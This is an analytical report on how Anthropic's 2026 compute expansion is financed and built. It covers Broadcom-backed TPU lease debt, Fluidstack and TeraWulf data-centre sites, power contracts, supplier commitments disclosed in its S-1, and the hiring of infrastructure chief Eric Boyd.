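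According to Bloomberg's account of the filing, which 董 relays, if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to cover any shortfall between the racks' sale value and 72.5% of the unpaid lease amounts. For example, if Anthropic still owed $10 billion and the racks sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay at most $3.25 billion. If they sold for $7.25 billion or more, it would pay nothing. Broadcom thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

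The announcement describes the support as equal to the senior debt, which is 69% of the total debt. The support is limited to 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount. If that amount starts out equal to the $63 billion of total debt, the limit is $45.7 billion, about $2 billion more than the senior debt. The difference could cover missed interest and the cost of selling the racks.

The limit would be higher if "unpaid lease amounts" means the simple total of future rent, because rent includes interest. At 6% over five years, rent on $63 billion of equipment would total about $73 billion, and 72.5% of that is $53 billion. The first reading is more likely because it keeps the limit close to the senior debt, as announced.

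### Why some banks hesitated

The October deal nearly fell through, according to 董's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In the weeks before the announcement, some of the banks considered leaving because interest rates had risen, AI lending looked riskier, and they thought the deal paid them too little for that risk. Tan negotiated with bank executives over the final weekend and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses.

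The source does not give the new rates or say how the protection changed. Each extra percentage point of interest on $43.5 billion would add $435 million a year. The SPV can pay this only from Anthropic's rent, so either Anthropic pays more or Broadcom accepts a lower price for the equipment, which would let the same rent cover the higher interest. Tan may have agreed to a lower price, since he was the one negotiating, but the companies have not said.

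The banks were also worried about the wider market for AI debt. Bloomberg reported that companies and governments worldwide had raised more than $455 billion of AI-related financing in 2026 by late October. Some banks still held loans they had planned to sell, and others had sold loans at a discount to make room for new ones. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City even after roughly doubling the yield it offered. A bank with many unsold AI loans has good reason to ask for more money before it makes another, even if it expects Anthropic to pay.

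### Why less of the debt has Broadcom's support

The share of debt without Broadcom's support rose from 13% in June to 31% in October. Tan's last-minute weekend of negotiations, in which he reportedly gave the banks more protection, is unlikely to have caused the increase, because a similar share was already under discussion two months earlier. Dina reported on 21 August that Broadcom was discussing $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt for Anthropic and other companies. Junior debt would have made up 30 to 33% of that package.

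Broadcom most likely wanted to limit what it might owe. If it had supported 87% of the second financing, as it did with the first, its promise would have covered almost $55 billion. The new split reduced that amount by about $11 billion. The rating agency Moody's had warned about the risk of Broadcom making several such promises in a short time.

A larger share of junior debt also makes Broadcom less likely to have to pay. In the first deal, the racks have to sell for about 87% of the remaining debt to cover what the senior lenders are owed, if the SPV repays all three tranches at the same pace. In the second, 69 to 73% is enough. Used chips can lose value quickly, so this difference could be worth billions of dollars to Broadcom in a default.

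Lenders had also become more willing to rely on Anthropic itself. Epoch AI dates much of the first financing to early 2026, before most of the rise in Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which passed $47 billion by May. By October, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which would give it more cash to pay rent. That probably made the larger junior tranche possible, though part of it had no committed lender, which suggests that demand had limits. None of the companies has publicly explained the change. Broadcom's wish to limit its exposure therefore remains an inference, though it fits the size and timing.

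### How the debt has sold

Sources disagree about whether the lenders have finished selling the June debt. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that Apollo had not yet passed all of it on to other investors, but an Apollo spokesperson said the firm had completed the distribution. Both accounts could be true if Apollo counts debt as distributed once it is placed with investors inside its own group, such as the funds it manages or Athene, a retirement-savings company it owns that invests its customers' money. Outsiders cannot check this without a list of holders.

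The banks have not yet tested public demand for the October debt. They plan to sell about half of their senior loans as investment-grade bonds, in an offering of around $21 billion that could come as early as the first quarter of 2027. The SPV would repay the principal in instalments over the bonds' term of about five years. The banks are waiting until the chips start to arrive so that bond buyers will be lending against existing equipment.

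This delay is risky for the banks because they have agreed to a ceiling on the interest rate. If investors demand more than that by then, the banks will have to sell the bonds for less than face value or keep the loans. For a five-year bond that pays 6% and repays principal every quarter, the price falls by about 2.4% if the rate investors want rises by one percentage point. On $21 billion, the banks would lose about $500 million. Fees would offset some of this loss, but the risk helps explain why the banks pressed Tan for better terms.

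A successful sale would be good evidence that ordinary bond investors will finance AI chips on this scale if Broadcom backs the deal. It would show much less about how they judge Anthropic. The price of the junior debt is a better guide, but investment firms buy that debt privately and seldom publish what they pay.

### The plan for more than 20 gigawatts

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intended the June deal to be the first of many. They are targeting more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, under a wider programme that has the same name as the first SPV, AI XPV Platform. Apollo and Blackstone's credit and insurance business are the first "anchor investors", meaning they invest early and help attract other investors.

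The October deal is less clearly part of this plan. It uses a new SPV, and the announcement mentions neither the platform nor Apollo, which was in talks in August to take part. But the deal finances the same kind of equipment for the same customer, so it may still count towards the 20 gigawatts. If it does, the two deals cover about 3 gigawatts at June's price, or 15% of the target.

The other 17 gigawatts would cost about $590 billion at that price. To raise this by the end of 2028, the platform's partners would need about $23 billion a month from November 2026. That is about half of what all AI borrowers together were raising when banks began to hesitate, which was around $45 billion a month in the first ten months of 2026.

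Anthropic might account for most of it. Broadcom's September forecasts for Anthropic add up to 16 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028, though some of that capacity could be financed in other ways, including through Anthropic's share offering.

Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. It expected the first deals to create a record of payments that would make later ones larger and cheaper. So far the deals have become larger, but Tan reportedly had to raise the rate to complete the second one, less than five months after the first. Anthropic had made very few rent payments by then, so lenders had little record to judge.

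Broadcom's ability to guarantee the debt may become a problem before the supply of lenders does. If it backed 69% of the debt, as in October, on 20 gigawatts of chips, its guarantees would total about $476 billion, roughly four times the AI revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. It would never owe all of this at once, because each guarantee shrinks as the customer pays rent. But the total is so large that later deals will probably need a larger share of debt without Broadcom's backing, a second guarantor or much more of the AI developers' own money.

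## Where the chips will run and what could delay them

TPUs need buildings with enough power and cooling, and these take longer to get than the chips, so Anthropic commits to space early. It obtained its first large group of sites through Fluidstack, a UK-based company that develops and runs AI data centres. The two companies announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, with sites due to open throughout 2026. It was Anthropic's first major data-centre project outside the cloud providers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

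### How the Fluidstack sites work

At each site, a developer contributes land, permits and a grid connection, and sets up a project company. The project company borrows from institutional investors, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which starts paying rent on each part of the building when that part is ready. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. The project company uses Fluidstack's rent to repay its lenders, and Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack defaults.

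Google earns money when more TPUs go into service, so its motive is similar to Broadcom's in the chip financing. Anthropic gets data centres without owning land or managing construction. Lockwood describes Fluidstack as a buffer between Anthropic and that work.

Epoch AI identified five of these sites.

| Site | State | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
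| Lake Mariner | New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Probably Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
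| Total | | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 all started as bitcoin miners. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so they already had large grid connections, which are now the hardest thing for AI developers to get. Debt per megawatt is much higher at River Bend and Meridian Arc than at the other sites. Rising construction costs may explain part of the difference, and the developers may have put in less of their own money.

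These sites are mainly for the first gigawatt of TPUs, which began to arrive in 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites reports that the chips in the June financing would go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The other four sites are in New York, Texas and Louisiana, which suggests that Meridian Arc is in Indiana. Since the financing covers somewhat more than 1 gigawatt, the five sites could have room for up to about 400 megawatts of the newer chips.

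### Lake Mariner

Fluidstack has three ten-year leases at Lake Mariner, in western New York, worth about $6.7 billion in total. It can extend them, which would raise that to about $16 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). TeraWulf promised to pay for finishing the buildings, and its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest.

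Google's support is also worth up to $3.2 billion. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*.

The interest rate is two percentage points higher than on the largest part of the June chip debt, even though Google is a very strong guarantor. The main reason is probably that Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease does, so the lenders depend on TeraWulf during construction. Google agreed to pledge its warrants as collateral until the project was complete, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025). But the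 warrants are weak protection because they would lose much of their value if TeraWulf failed to finish the buildings.

The debt is due in 2030, well before the leases end. The rent averages $670 million a year and the interest costs $248 million, so TeraWulf can easily pay the interest but is unlikely to have saved the $3.2 billion it owes by then. It will probably have to borrow again to repay it, which should be easy if Fluidstack has been paying on time.

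The first of the three buildings, CB3, began earning rent on 13 July 2026, and TeraWulf expected the 168-megawatt CB4 to be fully running by the end of the year, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). By November, Fluidstack had equipment installed and powered in two of CB4's four halls. TeraWulf now expects to finish the last building, CB5, by the end of March 2027. It originally planned to open CB5 in the second half of 2026, according to *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google's $3.2B Backing* (The Energy Mag, 2025), so the building is at least three months late.

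CB4 and CB5 account for 336 of Fluidstack's 378 megawatts at the site, so only about 42 megawatts, or 11%, was in full operation a year after the companies signed the leases, even though the site already had power.

### Sites for the 3.5 gigawatts

Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic has published a list of sites for the capacity due from 2027. Much of it will probably go into Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to lease chips itself and put them in dedicated data centres that partners run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the $125.2 billion chip lease as part of this plan. The first of these data centres opened in 2026, and Anthropic's S-1 names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, according to Global Data Center Hub.

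The best candidate among the newer sites is TeraWulf's Justified campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. In July, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease there for 401 megawatts, worth about $19 billion, directly with TeraWulf rather than through Fluidstack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear which chips Anthropic would install. TPUs are the most likely, because Google has since agreed to support the rent and the opening date fits the Broadcom deal. Google's support ends if Anthropic gets a high enough credit rating, and TeraWulf can pass the cost of that support on to Anthropic.

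By June, Anthropic also had more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US sites totaling over 1 gigawatt, according to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, which cites The Information and Reuters. Together, these agreements, Hawesville and the spare room at the five Fluidstack sites come to about 1.4 gigawatts if the agreements include Hawesville, or about 1.8 if they don't. That leaves at least 1.7 of the 3.5 gigawatts without a site that outsiders can identify.

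The same gap exists across all of Anthropic's computing contracts. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts by October, of which only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts was for specific sites. The other buildings may still exist. When Anthropic rents from a cloud company, that company chooses the building and may never announce it. Developers also often keep a tenant's name secret.

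### Power contracts

Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Some are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic will pay whatever the fuel costs. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's power purchase contract.

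Developers want such terms because they can't finance a power plant until they have a buyer who will pay for decades. Under the fuel clause, even a large rise in gas prices would add little to Anthropic's total costs. A simple gas turbine burns roughly 9.5 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour, so for a gigawatt running all year, each extra dollar per million BTU would add about $83 million to the fuel bill. Chip rent on a gigawatt averages about $8 billion a year at the prices in the Broadcom lease. A shortage of gas or pipeline capacity would do more damage, because it could leave the chips without power. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that it expects more competition for both.

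Anthropic has started buying power equipment itself. It agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators and the engineering and construction work to install them, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). The seller, OnePWR Solutions, had already reserved the generators from Caterpillar, and Anthropic took over that reservation. They should become available within two years, which is too late for some of the 2027 chips.

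About a quarter of the power at Anthropic's known sites will come from on-site gas plants, according to Better Data Center Project. It estimates that in 2028 gas will supply 87% of Anthropic's US power and coal another 11%. These shares are high partly because the estimate uses the plants that would run harder to meet Anthropic's extra demand, which are mostly fossil-fuelled, rather than the grid's average mix.

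### Five-year chips in twenty-year buildings

Anthropic leases its TPUs for five years, but it has the Hawesville building for 20. Fluidstack's Barber Lake lease, originally for ten years, now runs for 20 and is worth $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Its commitment at Abernathy is for 25 years, according to Paul, Weiss's *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*.

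When the first chip leases at Hawesville end, in about 2032 or 2033, Anthropic will still owe some 15 years of rent on the building, or about $14 billion. To use the space, it will need new chips or a lower rent on the old ones. It could fill the building with four successive sets of chips over the life of the building lease. If demand for Claude falls, Anthropic can let the chip leases expire but will still have to pay for the building, and possibly for its power.

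Anthropic accepts this risk because an empty building costs much less than idle chips. Rent at Hawesville averages $950 million a year, while TPUs to fill it would cost about $3.2 billion a year at the prices in the Broadcom lease. Anthropic explains in its S-1 that data centres take longer to obtain but are a smaller part of the total cost, so it can reserve them early and choose the chips later. It normally orders computing capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead.

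Keeping the site is also valuable because the same grid connection can support more computing with each generation of chips. But newer racks may be heavier, draw more power each and need different cooling, so Anthropic or its landlord may have to rebuild parts of a data hall before replacing the chips.

The S-1 terms are riskier for power plant owners than for chip owners, because a lender can sell a TPU rack to another user, but a gas plant built for one data centre can't easily move. Global Data Center Hub argues that such a plant depends mainly on Anthropic's ability to keep paying for two decades. A plant with a grid connection could sell its power to other customers, though perhaps at a lower price.

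### What could delay the chips

Tan's remarks in September are the clearest evidence that buildings limit deployment. Broadcom expected to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors to its large customers over two years, but Tan said customers would not necessarily deploy all 30 gigawatts of this equipment in that time, CRN reported. He named late building shells as one possible cause of delay.

Anthropic plans to increase its total computing capacity from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would add 4.5 gigawatts from all suppliers in 2027, but Broadcom alone forecast 5 gigawatts of TPUs for Anthropic that year. Both figures can be right only if some of the TPUs have no building to run in until 2028, or if Anthropic retires or gives up other capacity.

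A month's rent on a gigawatt of TPUs is about $670 million. Anthropic would owe this even while the chips sit idle if its lease starts when the racks are delivered. If the lease starts only once they are installed, the owner would wait for its money instead. The contract's exact rule is not public. According to Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Anthropic is pressing its partners to open sites sooner because each server that starts work early could be very profitable.

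Memory and substrate shortages could delay the chips even where a building is ready, but delays in connecting to the grid take longer to fix. At Muskie, another Kentucky site that TeraWulf is planning, the local utility can begin delivering the first 500 megawatts in 2028. The next 500 need a new gas plant, which regulators may approve by mid-2027 and which should open in 2031. TeraWulf hopes to get some of that second 500 megawatts in 2029. It has not announced Anthropic as a tenant at Muskie, but any developer starting a large site now faces similar waits. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that transformers, turbines and substation equipment can also take years to arrive.

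Hawesville should be faster because it already has transmission lines from an earlier industrial user. In November, TeraWulf was driving the foundation piles, had completed about 90% of the engineering drawings and had secured more than 80% of the equipment with long delivery times. It expects to hand over the buildings in stages from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, so the site can take few of the chips that Broadcom ships in 2027. In July, TeraWulf had expected to deliver the full 401 megawatts in early 2028, so the end date may have slipped by a few months.

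The project is also getting more expensive. TeraWulf had earlier estimated that the buildings and site infrastructure would cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. By November it expected to pay $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. It had not yet raised the project debt or agreed on a maximum price with Fluor, its construction contractor. Cipher has responded to higher construction costs by settling a building's design before it signs a lease, according to 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which makes budget overruns less likely but could slow new agreements.

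Local opposition is a smaller risk on present evidence. The Hawesville site has drawn "pushback" (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*), but construction has gone ahead. TeraWulf expects to create 800 to 1,000 temporary construction jobs but only about 95 permanent ones. Higher electricity bills are a common objection to data centres, but TeraWulf has agreed to pay for the transmission upgrades at Hawesville, and Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

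Investors also worry that developers will be left with half-built sites that lack tenants, power or grid connections. TeraWulf's shares fell sharply in the month before late October. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, replied that "we don't build on spec" and that TeraWulf secures power, tenants and financing before it builds (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*). At Hawesville, though, work on the foundations began before all the financing was in place.

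*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's amended S-1, across all suppliers, are for capacity that is still uncertain, because they depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be cancelled. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, so any failed projects would mostly affect 2028 and later.

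## Anthropic's wider compute strategy and the hiring of Eric Boyd

Anthropic was short of computing power in April 2026, and none of the 3.5 gigawatts from Broadcom was due before 2027. Over the next six months Anthropic signed large contracts for chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, partly to ease the shortage and partly to avoid relying on TPUs. It also hired Eric Boyd, who had run Microsoft's AI platform, to build and run its computing systems.

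### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic made the largest of its other deals on 20 April, two weeks after the Broadcom announcement, securing up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon. Most of this is for Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs for its own data centres. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips and expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026, so most of the 5 gigawatts will come later. Amazon said Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years, which also pays for tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

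*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google signed a new cloud contract in March 2026 and amended it several times, most recently in October. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, well above the minimum in the S-1 filing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two figures may cover different agreements, so the filing doesn't necessarily correct the report.

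Anthropic had already agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The minimum purchase has since grown by half, and the contract period began only in November 2026.

SpaceX could supply computers much sooner. In May 2026 Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre full of Nvidia chips, and soon added space at a second site, Colossus II. Verdict reported a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Further deals through October raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion. Zinner puts the monthly fee at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, has delivered everything, and Anthropic expected that to happen in December.

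Anthropic doesn't have to spend all of this. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards.

| Supplier | Agreed | Chips | Size | Form of contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2026 | Trainium | Up to 5 GW | Minimum of $110.0 billion to April 2036 |
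| Google Cloud | March 2026 | TPUs | Part of about 5 GW from Google and Broadcom | Minimum of $121.3 billion to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Nvidia | $44.9 billion | Minimum spending to mid-2033 |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Nvidia | Over 300 MW at first, then more | Up to $120.5 billion, cancellable from early 2027 |
| AMD | July 2026 | MI450 | Up to 2 GW | Purchase of capacity, with an AMD investment |
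| Volta Infra | 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 133 MW in Norway | $10 billion over six years |

The AMD agreement adds a second maker of general-purpose GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported it on 22 July. According to Constantin's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (2026), the first gigawatt should arrive in AMD's Helios racks in the first half of 2027, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

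Anthropic has looked as far as Norway for capacity, though the site there is small. The supplier, Volta Infra, was seven months old when Forkast described the deal. JPMorgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if its client does not, because a company that new has little credit of its own. Anthropic also buys from specialist cloud companies. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors lists a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave. In *Adding it Up* (2026), the firm also found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus does not name.

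The published power figures add up to about 13.4 gigawatts, counting 6 gigawatts of TPUs, which is about 45% of the total. Better Data Center Project counted a fairly close 15 gigawatts in October, and Microsoft, Colossus II and the smaller suppliers could account for the difference. The TPU share will be much larger if Broadcom's forecast of 16 gigawatts for Anthropic by 2028 proves right.

### What the totals in the S-1 count

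News reports based on Anthropic's S-1 have given totals from about $270 billion to $900 billion. The totals cover different things, and some include the same contracts.

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the firmest figures. Anthropic owes them "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted by Zinner. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay any shortfall, subject to some adjustments. It can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem, though it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. The three minimums total $276.2 billion. Reports from October give $269.4 billion because the Google figure was then $114.5 billion. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic raised the Google figure a week later.

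| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not yet started |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including SpaceX's maximum and smaller suppliers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases, apparently with the later TPU capacity |
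| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing of 10 November |

Besides the $321.4 billion of leases, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments on 30 June. Global Data Center Hub warns against adding the two because the filing's categories overlap. If a cloud contract reserves particular machines for Anthropic, accountants may treat that part as a lease, so the contract can belong in both categories.

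Forlini's total of up to $567 billion is $417 billion plus the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for later TPU capacity. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but that can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date are $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases, or $105 billion at most.

The $750 billion figure comes from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn does not show the sum, but $475 billion of cloud purchases, the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and $150 billion of later TPU capacity add up to almost exactly that. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put $800 billion in the headline, which may include a larger figure for the Broadcom leases. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic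 compute contracts*, gives $161.2 billion for those leases, which would bring Kahn's total to $786 billion. The extra $36 billion is close to the size of the June chip financing, so it could be the lease on the first gigawatt.

Anthropic's own total for its compute commitments is the best one to use. It was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It already includes the three cloud minimums, so adding them would count them twice. It leaves out the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors classed about $214 billion of the commitments as uncertain or cancellable, which leaves a little under $690 billion in firmer commitments.

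About half of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and might be unable to pay if it bought too much. He said it planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Its commitments have grown at least eightfold since then, so either its low-growth forecast has risen sharply or it now accepts more risk.

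### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Claude runs on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and will also run on AMD GPUs. The software that runs a trained model depends on the particular chip, although the model itself does not.

Engineers first have to write or adapt the most heavily used routines for each kind of chip. Then they decide how to divide the model among chips, which differ in memory and in how fast they can exchange data. A model that fits on four chips of one kind may need eight of another. Finally, they check that Claude gives equally good answers on every kind of chip. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, and a bug in one chip's compiler can affect only the users whose requests go to that kind of chip. The engineers have to repeat much of this work for every new model and every new generation of hardware.

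Anthropic assigns work to chips across its cloud providers using software that its S-1 describes as a "proprietary orchestration layer", which the company says took years of significant investment. Customer requests are easy to spread across chips because each one is separate. A large training run is harder to split, so Anthropic can't treat its chips as fully interchangeable.

Anthropic has not published how much of its engineers' time this takes. Google's and Nvidia's software is mature, but AMD's needs work. Anthropic's agreement with AMD includes using Claude to speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's programming software. The effort makes sense at Anthropic's size. It spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter. At that rate, saving even 5% by matching jobs to chips would be worth nearly $2 billion a year, enough to pay almost 2,000 engineers $1 million each.

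Outsiders can't easily tell whether TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia chips. The Norwegian deal works out to about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt of Nvidia chips, presumably including the building. A gigawatt of TPUs at the prices in the Broadcom lease, in a building at Hawesville's rent and with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $11 billion a year. The difference is too small to show which is cheaper, since a gigawatt of one chip does not do the same amount of computing as a gigawatt of the other. Anthropic can time its own programs on both, so it knows far more about their relative cost than its suppliers' other customers do.

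That knowledge helps Anthropic negotiate new contracts, since Amazon and Google each know that Anthropic can buy its next gigawatt of computing capacity from the other. But moving existing work away from Google would not reduce the $121.3 billion minimum.

Using several kinds of chip also protects Anthropic if one design is late or faulty. It gives less protection against a general shortage, because TSMC makes the main chips for all four families and they compete for the same kind of memory.

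### Research and customers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn, about $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, went to serving customers, which is consistent with Downing's "less than a third". That leaves up to $6.5 billion for research and development. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this is more than the total spent on computing, so it probably includes other research costs.

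The split is partly an estimate, because Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, fungible pool", in the words of its S-1. The same machines may serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. When demand jumps, Anthropic can take chips from research to keep Claude available, but doing so for long would delay its next models.

The large research share also means Anthropic would not need all its new chips to serve its present customers. If sales were disappointing, it could use the extra capacity for research, though this would bring in no money to pay the rent.

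### Eric Boyd and the shortage of 2026

Boyd announced on 7 April, the day after the Broadcom filing, that he was joining Anthropic as head of infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure*, 2026). He had spent nearly 17 years at Microsoft. He started in 2009 as general manager of development for Bing's advertising, became president of the AI platform in 2015 and took over the Azure AI team in 2018 (Haranas, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, 2026). He oversaw more than 1,500 people there.

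Boyd recently led the hardware and software engineering that supported both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure, according to Redmondmag's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* (2026). He therefore already knew what it took to run Claude for many business customers and how a cloud company divides scarce chips between competing AI developers.

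Boyd's job is to build and expand the infrastructure for both research and products, according to a post by Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, quoted in Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*. Others are more involved in obtaining computing capacity. Co-founder Tom Brown is chief compute officer, and Tim Hughes, who joined in February from the data-centre company Stack Infrastructure, is in charge of energy, leasing and land. Boyd arrived too late to have negotiated the TPU deal, but his team has to make the chips useful.

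When Boyd joined, Anthropic was struggling to keep its services running smoothly because use of Claude Code, its programming tool, had grown so quickly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic hires Microsoft's Azure AI chief to fix its infrastructure problems*. When an AI company runs out of spare chips, it has to make users wait, turn some requests away or limit each person's usage. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs in the past. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, a related product, surprised the company.

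The clearest change since April is that Anthropic has more computers. In May, Brown wrote that Claude would start answering requests on Colossus within days, Techopedia reported. Anthropic could move that fast because Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, which is probably the best example so far of the benefit of its multi-chip software.

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. SpaceX's fee of $1.25 billion a month would account for $3.75 billion of this if Anthropic counts it as short-term. The extra capacity helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, although $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations also contributed. Revenue per dollar spent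 on computing fell from a little over $2 to $1.72.

The TPU deal should let Anthropic avoid some of this expense. It can start cancelling the SpaceX contracts in early 2027, when the first of Broadcom's new chips should arrive. If the chips or buildings are late, Anthropic will probably have to keep paying SpaceX.

Anthropic has continued to strengthen its compute team. In July it reportedly hired Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Recruits Monzo Co-Founder to Tackle Compute Issues*, 2026). Google's head of data-centre design joined in October, according to Udinmwen's *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (2026). With so much new capacity and so many new people, outsiders can't easily tell how much Boyd has contributed to any improvement in Claude's reliability.

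### Google's and Amazon's money

Google and Amazon both agreed to invest more in Anthropic around the time they signed their cloud contracts. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under a March agreement, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under an April one, according to Zinner. Both also promised more money later, but on different conditions.

Google will provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. The money also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets, but Rijo reported that it blacked them out in the published contract, so investors can't tell how demanding they are. Google could also buy up to $10 billion of shares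 alongside the IPO, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains part of this arrangement. Google joined the private share sale in November, so between $10 billion and $20 billion probably remains.

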